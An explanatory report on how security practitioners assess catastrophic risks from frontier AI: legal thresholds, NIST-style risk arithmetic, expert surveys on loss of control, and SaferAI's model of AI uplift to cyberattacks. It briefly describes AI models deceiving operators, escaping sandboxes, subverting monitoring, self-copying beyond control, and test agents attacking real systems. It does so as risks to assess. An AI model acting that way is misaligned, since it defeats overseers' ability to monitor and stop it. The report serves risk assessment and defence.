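# How security practitioners assess catastrophic risks from frontier AI

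## What counts as a catastrophe, and how security work measures risk

Security practitioners defend computer systems, investigate breaches, analyse threats or audit safeguards. In the 2020s some of them went beyond this usual work to assess how likely the most capable AI systems are to cause a disaster, or to help someone else cause one. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to apply the profession's methods to AI. By 2026 practitioners' work on these risks included answering surveys, building loss models, investigating incidents and drafting safeguards.

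Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. That definition shifts as the technology advances, which makes it awkward to use in a law. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, therefore uses a threshold based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The law defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

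### The threshold for a catastrophe

A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths, very large economic loss or lasting loss of human control. SB 53 puts numbers on it. In the text archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the term covers any foreseeable and material risk that the way a developer builds, stores, uses or releases such a model will play a material part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or in property damage or loss of "more than one billion dollars". The harm must come from "a single incident", and the model must have done one of three things in it:

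- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes harm from information available elsewhere in much the same form, harm from lawful federal activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

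A billion dollars is far above the losses security teams usually deal with. The average data breach worldwide cost $4.99 million, according to IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026*, so it would take about 200 average breaches to reach California's figure. This comparison shows only scale, because IBM's total includes detection work and lost business, while the act counts property losses. Conventional attacks occasionally cost that much. In February 2024, a ransomware attack (criminals lock up data and demand payment) took the systems of Change Healthcare, an American processor of medical claims, offline for months. Its owner, UnitedHealth, first expected the attack to cost $1.6 billion that year, but the total reached $3.1 billion, Healthcare Dive reported.

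Other definitions set a much higher threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reserves the word for widespread harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. It treats existential risk, a threat to humanity's long-term potential, as a subset of catastrophic risk. Several million deaths is tens of thousands of times California's threshold. Two experts who each give "a 5 percent chance of catastrophe" may therefore disagree enormously about the risk, which makes such a probability nearly useless unless they also define catastrophe.

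### Three routes

Security practitioners examine three ways in which a frontier model could lead to harm on this scale. The most familiar is misuse, in which a criminal gang, a terrorist group or a state uses a model to do something it could not otherwise do, or to do it faster and against more targets. Uplift is the increase in success, volume or reach that an attacker gets from AI. For weapons of mass harm, Chin describes a chain from a model with the relevant knowledge, through the release of an agent such as a pathogen, to mass injury and death. The cyberattack clause in the California definition appears to exclude a break-in in which a gang directs a model at every stage, however large the damage, because the gang is exercising human oversight.

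Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its operators don't intend and can't stop. Concern about it has grown with agents, which are AI models that use software tools to act over many steps. Agents can do damage without a person carrying out each step. Chin distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control.

The remaining route is theft of a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Whoever holds a copy can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can neither monitor it nor switch it off. Theft injures people only through what the thief does next, and SB 53 reflects this by counting stolen weights as a "critical safety incident" only where death or bodily injury results. Ee and colleagues distinguish attacks on a model from attacks that use a model to affect the world, and theft is an attack of the first kind that can enable the second.

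### The working tools, applied to a hospital

The profession's methods grew up around much smaller events, and a hospital that fears ransomware shows how they fit together.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guides much of the profession follows, defines risk in its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* as a function of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. For an attack, the analyst first estimates the chance that someone attempts it within a stated period, based on the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets. The analyst then estimates the chance that an attempt leads to harm, and combines the two. Suppose the hospital's analysts put the chance of an attempt in the coming year at 20 percent and the chance that it succeeds at 25 percent, which gives a combined likelihood of 5 percent. For the impact, they could use the industry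 average of $6.64 million per healthcare breach, which Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare data breaches cost $6.64M on average* (2026) takes from IBM's research. Multiplying likelihood by impact gives an exposure of $332,000 a year. Many organisations skip the arithmetic and use grades from "very low" to "very high". NIST warns that experts drawing on their own experience can assign quite different grades unless each grade is clearly defined.

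The number is based on a threat model, a structured account of who might attack what, by which steps, and with what result. For the hospital, the attacker is a gang that wants money, the targets are patient records and the systems that run admissions, and the result is cancelled treatment and a ransom demand. NIST advises analysts to study the whole chain of steps, because an attacker can reach some weaknesses only after exploiting others.

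Analysts commonly fill in the steps using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour in real attacks, maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. A "tactic" is the attacker's purpose at a given stage, and a "technique" is the method used to achieve it. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics and 227 techniques for ordinary corporate networks as of October 2026. For health organisations, MITRE's *Understand Adversary Tactics & Techniques* identifies the techniques common in ransomware attacks and ways to detect them and limit their effects. One plausible sequence follows.

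| The attacker's step | What may reveal it | Matching safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Emails a malicious link or attachment to staff | Scanning of links and documents | Staff training, antivirus software, web restrictions |
| Switches off security tools | Checks that the tools are still running | Tighter user and file permissions |
| Searches for files worth locking | Unusual search commands | None listed |
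| Copies records out, to threaten publication | Uncommon flows of data | Network intrusion prevention |
| Disables recovery features | Commands aimed at recovery services | Backups kept offline or unalterable |
| Encrypts the files | Large numbers of file changes | A backup and recovery plan |

The right-hand column lists controls, which are technical or organisational safeguards that lower the chance or the harm of an incident. Backups let the hospital restore its data without paying, though they do little to keep the gang out. MITRE's *Data Encrypted for Impact* (2019), the catalogue's entry for the last step, recommends storing backups off the main system and protecting them from the methods attackers use to destroy them. Backups don't help with records the gang has already copied, which is one reason to layer controls. Ee and colleagues recommend this principle, called defence in depth,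 for frontier AI. They also noted in 2023 that NIST's cybersecurity catalogue listed about 1,000 controls and that AI had no equivalent.

If tested backups would halve the hospital's expected loss, they are worth up to $166,000 a year. Security staff record this reasoning in the risk register, a table of risks with their severity, owner and response. The hospital's entry might list ransomware, its 5 percent probability and $332,000 expected annual loss, the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for the organisation's security, as owner, and a restoration test due in March. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) describes the register as how security staff present their risks to senior management, alongside legal and financial ones. It also notes that organisations often estimate the dollar value of cyber risk ad hoc and less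 rigorously than that of other risks.

Two practices test this on-paper analysis against the hospital's actual systems. In red-teaming, a friendly team plays the attacker. MITRE (2019) describes red teams using ATT&CK to imitate particular groups of attackers so that defenders can find and fix gaps in their tools and procedures. The hospital's red team might send the fake email, see who clicks, and then try to reach the backup server. In an audit, someone independent of the people who run a control checks the evidence that it exists and works. The auditor asks for the log of the last restoration test and does not accept a policy document promising such tests as a substitute.

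### Where the tools strain

Ransomware suits these methods because it happens often and leaves records. The single ATT&CK entry on encryption lists dozens of criminal groups and malicious programs that have used it. Insurers and researchers can count cases, a hospital can compare itself with its neighbours, and an analyst whose estimate of 5 percent is badly wrong will probably find out within a few years.

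None of that holds for an event that has never happened. The first source of uncertainty listed in NIST's guide is the limited extent to which the future will resemble the past. Without past cases, the estimated exposure depends heavily on a guessed probability. A billion-dollar incident with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 gives an exposure of $100,000, less than a third of the hospital's figure for ransomware. At 1 in 100, the exposure is $10 million, thirty times the hospital's figure. An analyst may have no sound basis for choosing between the two probabilities.

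A second difficulty is how security teams rank threats. The NIST guide rates a threat's relevance on a scale, from highest to lowest: "confirmed" if the organisation has seen it, "expected" if its peers or partners have, "anticipated" if a trusted source has reported it, "predicted" if a trusted source has forecast it, and "possible" if a somewhat credible source has described it. Ransomware ranks at or near the top for any hospital, while a model that escapes its developer and kills fifty people ranks at the bottom. This ranking is sensible for a team with a limited budget, but it measures evidence of occurrence, not the size of the harm, so teams can overlook the worst outcomes because they have never happened.

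An assessment of one hospital can treat that hospital's worst case as the upper limit on harm, but NIST cautions that this limit may not hold when several risks materialise at once. The Change Healthcare attack is a partial example, since an intrusion at one claims processor caused billing problems for providers across the United States. If thousands of organisations rely on the same AI model, a flaw in it could affect all of them in the same week, and no single hospital's risk register would show the total harm.

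Intent, capability and targeting are questions about an attacker. Chin points out that the phrase "threat modelling" also implies one, whereas some AI risks involve no clear threat actor. Treating a misbehaving agent as a kind of malicious employee helps analysts decide what access to give it. It does not help them much in estimating how often the agent will misbehave, because they have no motive or criminal record to examine.

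These are reasons for caution about the final number, but they are weaker reasons to abandon the method, because the steps of an unprecedented event may have precedents. Chin's pathways rest on this idea, which lets an assessor look for points where a safeguard could stop the sequence, even when no one knows the probability of the whole sequence. Evidence on individual steps is also accumulating. MITRE's October 2026 release added techniques that rely on AI and a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

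### AI safety and cybersecurity

Much of the writing on catastrophic AI risk comes from a different profession, AI safety, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended. In September 2026 three AI risk researchers briefed US senators on the dangers. In *Secure What Is Already Here*, the digital forensics specialist Rob T. Lee (2026) objected that none of the three had made a career in cybersecurity, forensics or incident response. He compares AI safety to teaching a teenage driver the rules of the road, and cybersecurity to making sure that the car's seatbelts, engine and brakes work. In his account, safety researchers define how a system should behave, and security staff test the system, its sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain it) and the controls around it. When the system crosses a boundary, forensic investigators reconstruct what happened and incident responders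 contain the damage. Those in charge of governance decide which actions to automate and which must wait for a person.

Lee's most persuasive point is that when a model lies to its operators or breaks out of a sandbox, people should treat it as an incident, with a timeline, evidence and a cost. He complains that others study it as a quirk of personality. The driving analogy is weaker, because brakes do not normally have to withstand a driver who is trying to disable them. A model may deceive its developer to subvert monitoring, which SB 53 counts as a critical safety incident when it materially raises catastrophic risk. The behaviour and the containment have then failed together, and neither profession can assess the failure alone. Lee also holds that cybersecurity's job is to secure what already exists, not to predict whether humanity will survive the next five years. Most of his colleagues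 would recognise that description of their job, but assessing catastrophic risk requires some prediction, which others will have to provide if security practitioners do not.

The same job description explains why "AI security" means different things to the two groups. To many security professionals it means protecting the AI systems their employer has deployed: stopping data leaks, limiting what an agent may access, and satisfying regulators. Their employers hold them responsible for failures in these areas. IBM's 2026 report uses the phrase in this sense, and gives advice on controlling AI agents' identities and permissions and on protecting the data AI systems use. AI safety researchers use the phrase more broadly, to include keeping model weights away from foreign spies and protecting people from the model itself. A security officer can accept that these wider dangers are real but have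 no budget, mandate or data to assess them.

Within an organisation, the chief information security officer (CISO) is usually accountable for the assessment, and specialists do the work. NIST's guide lists penetration testers (who break into systems with permission), control assessors, risk assessors, inspectors general and auditors among those specialists. Assessments of catastrophic AI risk also involve national security analysts, forensic investigators, research institutes and the AI companies' own staff, who test models against capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a company promises added safeguards. Lee says Anthropic has experienced offensive security people on its red team. He thinks testing of frontier models still makes too little use of forensics and incident response, but he invites correction from anyone who runs those tests.

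## A survey that asked 111 national security practitioners for probabilities

When there are no past cases to count, an analyst can ask experts for their estimates. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked 111 national security practitioners more than 70 questions about AI, including the probability of losing control of AI and of an AI-caused catastrophe. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reported the results in September.

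In their foreword, IST's chief executive and a retired Air Force general compare the survey to a problem the physicist Arthur Compton faced in 1942, when he had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The comparison is generous, because physicists could calculate how nuclear reactions would behave in air. IST's figures are judgements, since nobody has equations for losing control of an AI system.

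### Who answered, and how

IST found its respondents through professional networks and asked them to suggest others. It sent 350 invitations and offered $150 for a completed questionnaire. Sixteen of the 111 answered in an interview and the rest online. About 87 percent worked or had worked for the US government, and half of those had at least ten years' service. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and senior staff of the National Security Council. Bridget Williams, a co-author from the Forecasting Research Institute, said at the launch event that her organisation had found this group very difficult to reach (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

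Only 16 percent of respondents, about 18 people, named cybersecurity as an area of expertise. Respondents could name more than one area, and 55 percent named technology or technology policy, 35 percent defence and weapons, and 28 percent diplomacy. The headline figures therefore mainly reflect the views of policy and defence officials rather than people who defend systems or investigate breaches. Still, more than 93 percent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy.

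The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, supported the survey as a partner. It is not neutral on the subject, having published a statement in October 2025 that called for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions. Two of the report's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in collecting probability estimates.

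Everyone answered the general questions, while the sections on cybersecurity, nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons were optional. For most questions, respondents chose from a list, rated items or ranked their top three. They gave a percentage for loss of control and chose a range, such as one to under five percent, for each of the two questions about catastrophe. They also gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that human-level AI would exist. The median year given for a 50 percent chance was 2032.

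The three-date format let the team check whether answers were coherent, since the date for a 10 percent chance cannot be later than the date for a 50 percent chance. Two respondents gave their dates in exactly reverse order, so the team reversed them. Another 17 gave dates in some other impossible order, and the team kept only their middle date. About one respondent in six therefore made an error when expressing uncertainty in numbers. Answers about loss of control and catastrophe could not be checked this way. The team found no percentages outside 0 to 100 but could rule out only typing errors on that basis.

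### Losing control, and mass death

The median respondent put the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 33 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, and 87 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or higher. Answers clustered towards the two ends of that 15 to 75 percent range, so relatively few were near the median.

The Institute for Security and Technology misreported this number in its own publicity. Its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), states that "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years", but 33 percent was the typical probability respondents gave, not the share of respondents who expected the scenario. Mauro quotes the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, as saying at the launch that respondents were "very confident" AI would escape human control in that time, although a person who gives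 an event a 33 percent chance thinks it twice as likely not to happen.

Respondents were far less pessimistic about mass death. Forty percent put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 at 5 percent or higher, and 26 percent put it at 10 percent or higher. A majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent.

These answers fit together only if many respondents believe that people could lose control of AI without millions dying. That is reasonable, since an agent that copied itself across rented servers and that no one could remove would be out of control even if it did little harm. But the question also seems to have covered a slower loss of control. Some respondents wrote about oversight eroding as organisations hand over tasks and staff lose skills, and 39 percent ranked "humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems"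 among the top three threats to US national security. The 33 percent probably mixes these quite different events. A security team would prepare for an escaped agent with monitoring and a way to shut it down, but these would do little about a decade of growing dependence.

### How IST computed the 61 percent

The press release opens with the claim that a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate. IST based this claim on the combined answers to two questions, the one about 10 million deaths and one about how high a risk of catastrophe would be acceptable in exchange for AI leadership and its economic and strategic benefits. On the second question, 35 percent of respondents set the limit below 1 percent, 26 percent set it at 5 percent or higher, and 24 percent said they were too uncertain to name one.

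The team then took each person who had given a definite answer to both questions and compared the two ranges. Only 56 people qualified. The published percentages correspond to these head counts:

| Estimated risk compared with the person's own limit | People | Share of the 56 |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 25 | 45% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% |
| In a lower range | 22 | 39% |

The top two rows add up to 61 percent. The method has the advantage of measuring people against their own standard, so respondents do not need to agree on an acceptable risk. Someone who tends to give high numbers may also do so on both questions, which would partly cancel out that tendency.

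The middle row makes the share "at or above" the limit uncertain. Someone who estimates a 2 percent risk and would accept 4 percent falls in the same range on both questions, so IST counts that person as "at or above" the limit although the estimate is below it. The true share among the 56 people who answered could be anywhere from 45 to 61 percent. The 34 in the top two rows are 31 percent of all 111 respondents, and nobody knows what the 55 who did not answer would have said if pressed. Even if the 56 were a random sample, which they are not, the margin of error would put the share anywhere from just under half to nearly three-quarters.

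The figure supports the claim that at least 25 experienced people, most of them probably current or former officials, think the risk is higher than the benefits justify. It does not establish what most national security practitioners think. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues overstate the result when they write that most experts believe the current risk already exceeds their own threshold, since fewer than half of the 56 put the risk in a higher range than their threshold. The press release gives the 61 percent without mentioning the 56.

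### The threats they ranked, and the cybersecurity answers

Seventy-two percent of respondents named adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, among the top three threats from AI to US national security. Automated disinformation followed at 51 percent, and security weaknesses in AI systems tied with the gradual loss of human agency at 39 percent. Misuse may have ranked first partly because the category is broad enough that a respondent worried about pandemics and one worried about power cuts could both choose it. Fifty-nine percent named slow response to AI-driven threats as a weakness in the country's defences, and 48 percent named legal and regulatory frameworks.

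Forty-two people answered the cybersecurity section. The report describes them as mostly cybersecurity experts, but only about 18 respondents named that field. The description could still be right if many of the others had it as a second specialism. With so few people, one changed answer moves a result by more than two percentage points.

Some 81 percent of respondents thought AI was very likely to improve every defensive capability on the list within five years, from finding and patching flaws to analysing malicious software. Yet 57 percent expected it to tilt the balance towards attackers. Both can be true if attackers benefit more than defenders, or sooner. Respondents also ranked the main challenges. Attacks that move faster than defenders can respond were in the top three for 70 percent, the lower level of skill that attackers will need for 68 percent, and the number of attacks for 57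 percent.

Respondents considered finding software flaws and turning them into weapons the most dangerous of five AI-enabled attack capabilities. Fifty-two percent rated it a critical risk, and 90 percent rated it critical or high. AI-enhanced social engineering, in which an attacker tricks people into giving access, came second, with 35 percent rating it critical. Twenty-three percent rated novel attack techniques critical.

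The written comments help explain that order. Several respondents expected AI to exploit unpatched software, poor password practice and similar neglect on a much larger scale. "I don't think AI systems will break security," one wrote, predicting that they would be very efficient at finding the gaps most organisations already have. Others pointed to water utilities, rural power companies and municipal systems, which provide essential services with few security staff. Respondents hoped that AI would help such defenders keep up, but some expected large companies to get most of the benefit while criminals' costs fell.

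This account of catastrophic risk is more useful than the probabilities alone because it describes a mechanism and suggests where to spend money. If thousands of small utilities share the same neglected weaknesses, a cheap tool that finds them could turn many small failures into one large one. The survey does not show how likely such an event is, or whether it would kill close to ten million people.

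The section on controlling errant agents asked whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. Nobody was highly confident. Twenty-eight percent were somewhat confident, 26 percent were not confident or thought it might be impossible, and 48 percent said it "depends entirely on implementation" (the published shares add up to slightly more than 100). The most common answer makes technical sense, because an agent with narrow permissions, closely watched logs and passwords that staff can cancel immediately is easier to stop than one with an administrator's access to everything. But respondents had also described poor basic security as widespread, which implies that many organisations will implement these safeguards badly.

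Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this result as doubt that operators could "detect, intervene, and restore safe behavior". Those are three separate abilities, but the published question covers only recovering control. An operator could take a week to notice that an agent was behaving unsafely and then shut it down within minutes. On a related question, 39 percent of respondents were confident that reliable warning signs would precede human-level AI, and 39 percent were sceptical.

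Ninety-three percent of respondents favoured some regulatory standard for AI cyber risks. They split between a federal baseline combined with sector rules (36 percent), standards for each sector (31 percent) and mandatory federal requirements across all sectors (26 percent). The Institute for Security and Technology told the press that 93 percent supported "mandatory regulations", but the survey report uses "mandatory" only for the last and smallest group.

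### Where the numbers could mislead

People who care about AI risk are more likely to spend 40 minutes answering questions about it, and IST acknowledges that its networks probably over-represent them. This bias would tend to push the probabilities upwards, by an unknown amount. IST also acknowledges that an all-American sample cannot represent other countries. IST showed every respondent the answer options in the same order, and people tend to favour items near the top of a list. The 16 who spoke to an interviewer may have given more socially acceptable answers than they would have in private.

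Unlike a hospital's forecasts of ransomware attacks, these forecasts can't be checked against experience. A respondent who puts the chance of AI escaping human control at 33 percent has no earlier cases to learn from, and neither does one who says 3 percent. Even informed people can reach very different estimates. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises a project that brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent, more than 160 times lower. Averaging such answers doesn't settle which group is right.

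Years of government service reduce this difficulty but do not remove it. A former official may know how slowly agencies respond in a crisis, or how often staff ignore alarms, which is directly relevant to whether people would contain a dangerous system. That knowledge is much less useful for estimating how often such a system would arise, because that depends on the technology.

The survey's timing is another weakness. It closed on 15 July 2026, before OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents under test had attacked real systems. Tkeshelashvili said in the press release that these incidents would have influenced the results. They would probably have lowered confidence in operators' ability to keep control, but the survey cannot show by how much. Respondents were also not all judging the same technology, because Anthropic released its Claude Mythos 5 model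 on 9 June, midway through the survey.

### Two larger panels

Researchers at the University of Queensland and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked a broader group about a longer list of dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports their Delphi study, in which experts give separate estimates, see the group's answers and then revise their own. It ran from September to November 2025 with 272 AI experts, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. Most of those who stated an employer worked for universities or other research organisations, and only 12 worked for governments. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. The study is not wholly independent of IST's, because Tkeshelashvili is one of its many authors, who include much of the expert panel.

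The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy. If organisations and governments added no new safeguards, the experts' average probability of a catastrophe was 21.5 percent for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0 percent for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" safeguards, both averages fell to about 12 percent.

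Taken at face value, these figures are alarming for a period ending in 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against adding up the risks because they overlap, but the chance of at least one catastrophe cannot be lower than the highest single estimate, about one in five. There are reasons to doubt the figures, however. Even with safeguards, the experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, and they put environmental harm from AI at 12 percent, the same as weapons. The financial threshold may also be easier to reach than the word "catastrophic" suggests. The researchers first set it at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

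The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel that includes professional forecasters as well as AI experts. In 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a report from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, drew on 277 experts, 58 "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record of predicting events) and 1,022 members of the public. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel answered questions about catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026, while IST's survey was open. The questions differ enough to make a direct comparison treacherous:

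| Survey | Event | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | AI operates outside human control | Within ten years | Median 33% |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | AI-caused catastrophe kills more than 10 million people | Before 2050 | 26% of respondents say at least 10% |
| Saeri and colleagues | AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks cause over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm | Late 2030 | Mean 21.0% |
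| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | Expert median 62% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2050 | Expert median 1% if AI advances slowly, 5% if rapidly |

The estimates depend heavily on how many deaths count as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought an AI-driven event with 50 deaths, close to California's legal definition of a catastrophe, was more likely than not. They gave a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity a chance of a few percent at most. Superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70 percent chance, higher than the experts did, so people who work on AI are not the only ones concerned about it.

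Differences in wording also only partly explain the disagreement between the panels. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller event, if it happened by 2050, would happen by 2031. Multiplied by the 62 percent chance that it happens by 2050, that gives roughly 15 percent by 2031. The Queensland and MIT experts gave a higher figure of 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks alone, even though their definition set a far higher threshold for deaths and their deadline was slightly earlier. Their definition also included damage to rights and institutions, which accounts for some of the gap. Self-selection may account for more of it. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists who volunteer for such studies may be unusually worried, and that superforecasters tend to give extreme outcomes lower probabilities than specialists do.

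The two surveys' agreement on how the dangers rank is better evidence than any of their percentages. When the Queensland and MIT experts chose their top three concerns from all 24 risks, they named weapons and cyberattacks most often, at 26.8 percent, and IST's respondents put adversarial misuse first. The two groups had different jobs and picked from different lists of options. A security team can reasonably use that result to decide which threat model to build first, but it cannot take a yearly probability of catastrophe from either study.

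All of these opinions can quickly become outdated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that within nine months its panel came to expect a greater impact from AI. Some of the panel's forecasts can be checked against the FBI's next annual total for losses from cyber-enabled crime. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses in 2025, and the median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI advances slowly and $31 billion if it advances rapidly.

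## Estimating how much AI adds to losses from cyberattacks

Survey respondents can give a probability without explaining it. Analysts who want to check the reasoning can divide a risk into parts, estimate each part and combine the results, as the hospital's analysts did for ransomware. SaferAI, a French AI risk management non-profit, used this method in nine models of cyberattacks published in December 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly cost of each type of attack when attackers get no real help from AI, and how that cost changes when they do.

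They were reacting to AI companies' reliance on capability thresholds. A company that tests only for ability does not measure harm, so it cannot tell how much its safeguards reduce the harm or whether they are sufficient. SaferAI's alternative has six steps:

1. Choose a set of attack scenarios.
2. Split each scenario into factors that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate every factor for attackers without useful AI.
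4. Choose tests of AI ability that are relevant to each factor.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could pass those tests.
6. Combine the estimates into a range of yearly losses.

### Nine scenarios and one formula

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) described each attack by its attacker, target and method, and counted 560 possible combinations. With advice from four cybersecurity experts, they reduced these to nine, favouring attacks that are common and realistic and that AI seemed likely to help. The attackers range from hobbyists to the strongest state agencies, on an existing five-grade scale.

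| Attacker | Attack |
|---|---|
| Amateur | Phishing emails, then invoice fraud |
| Very small group | Data theft using bought passwords |
| Very small group | Theft of passwords to sell to other criminals |
| Criminal syndicate | Flooding a company's systems with traffic |
| Criminal syndicate | Ransomware against a small or medium-sized company |
| Criminal syndicate | Ransomware against a large company |
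| Leading state-level hackers | Sabotage of a regional electricity company |
| Leading state-level hackers | Sabotage of a major electricity company |
| Top unit of a leading state | Theft of weapons designs from a defence contractor |

Every scenario uses the same formula:

Expected annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that every step succeeds × damage per successful attack

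In symbols, L = N × A × P × D. The probability P is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each term is the chance that a step succeeds if the previous one did. The steps are tactics from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. The team left out any tactic whose failure would not stop the attack.

Because the factors multiply, an AI that raised each of the four by 20 percent would roughly double the loss. For the same reason, defenders can halve the loss by halving the success rate of any one step.

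### A ransomware gang without AI

Murray and colleagues published one scenario in full, the ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. The attackers are a gang of about ten people with roughly $1 million in resources. Their victims have 75 to 250 employees and revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The gang breaks in through a known flaw in internet-facing software, copies the company's data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom.

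To count such gangs, the team started with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware rented from its developers. It assumed that about 200 were gangs of this size, that 40 percent of those attacked companies in this bracket, that 40 percent of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29 percent of those broke in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten gangs. The figure of 700 is uncertain because it covers only eight ransomware suppliers, and the team thought about 80 were active.

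The team estimated the number of attempts in three ways. A gang's working hours allowed about 150 attempts a year, records of past successes implied 350, and the income a gang needs to stay together implied 400. The team settled on 200. The two higher figures assume that about 10 percent of attempts succeed, but the model's success rate turned out to be 6.4 percent. At that rate, those two figures would rise to about 550 and 625, and using 550 instead of 200 would nearly triple the estimated loss.

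The team calculated the success rate by multiplying the gang's estimated chances of completing each of nine steps. It gave the gang a 60 percent chance of getting into the network (Initial Access), 50 percent of running its malicious code (Execution), 70 percent of gaining an administrator's powers, 85 percent of mapping the network and 65 percent of spreading to other machines. The estimates for the remaining steps were 90 percent for gathering the data, 90 percent for keeping contact with the infected machines, 85 percent for copying the data out and 80 percent for encrypting the files (Impact). The resulting success rate is only 6.4 percent, even though no step has worse than even odds.

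A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000. Recovery accounts for $650,000. The other $165,000 is the average ransom, on the assumption that 30 percent of victims pay a mean of $550,000 and the rest pay nothing. With the damage rounded to $0.8 million, the yearly loss without AI is:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

Murray and colleagues checked this against total ransom payments worldwide. If everyone in the ransomware trade earned as much as these gang members, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024. The figures match reasonably well for such a rough calculation, but the comparison does not test the recovery costs, which make up four-fifths of the damage.

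Each of the nine no-AI models had one outside expert reviewer. The team tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in a model, and the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer would notice a badly wrong figure, though the team tested only one person.

### Matching benchmark scores to attack steps

The team then had to connect an AI system's test results to what a gang could do with the system. The team examined more than 20 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and chose two. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

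Each factor is estimated from one benchmark. BountyBench is used for the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the chances of getting in, running code and gaining administrator privileges. Cybench is used for the chances of spreading and encrypting files, the chance that the victim pays, the size of the ransom and the cost of recovery. Some of these pairings are weak. Neither benchmark tests negotiation, and the team linked Cybench to ransoms partly because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well an AI could encrypt files. Murray and colleagues concede that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark.

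The team then ranked the tasks by difficulty. For Cybench, it used the time the fastest human team took to solve each task. BountyBench has no such measure, so the team had a language model rank the tasks and asked an expert to check part of the ranking. Experts could then suppose, for example, that a given task was the hardest an AI could reliably solve, and consider how likely a gang with full access to that AI would be to get into the network.

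Real AI systems do not solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench system in the analysis, a version of OpenAI's o3 model, had solved five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. The team added these ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks added up to no more than that. This gave 14 tasks, whose ranks add up to 105. The team therefore modelled the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although it had failed 12 of those 14 and solved three much harder ones.

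### Nine people and five simulated experts

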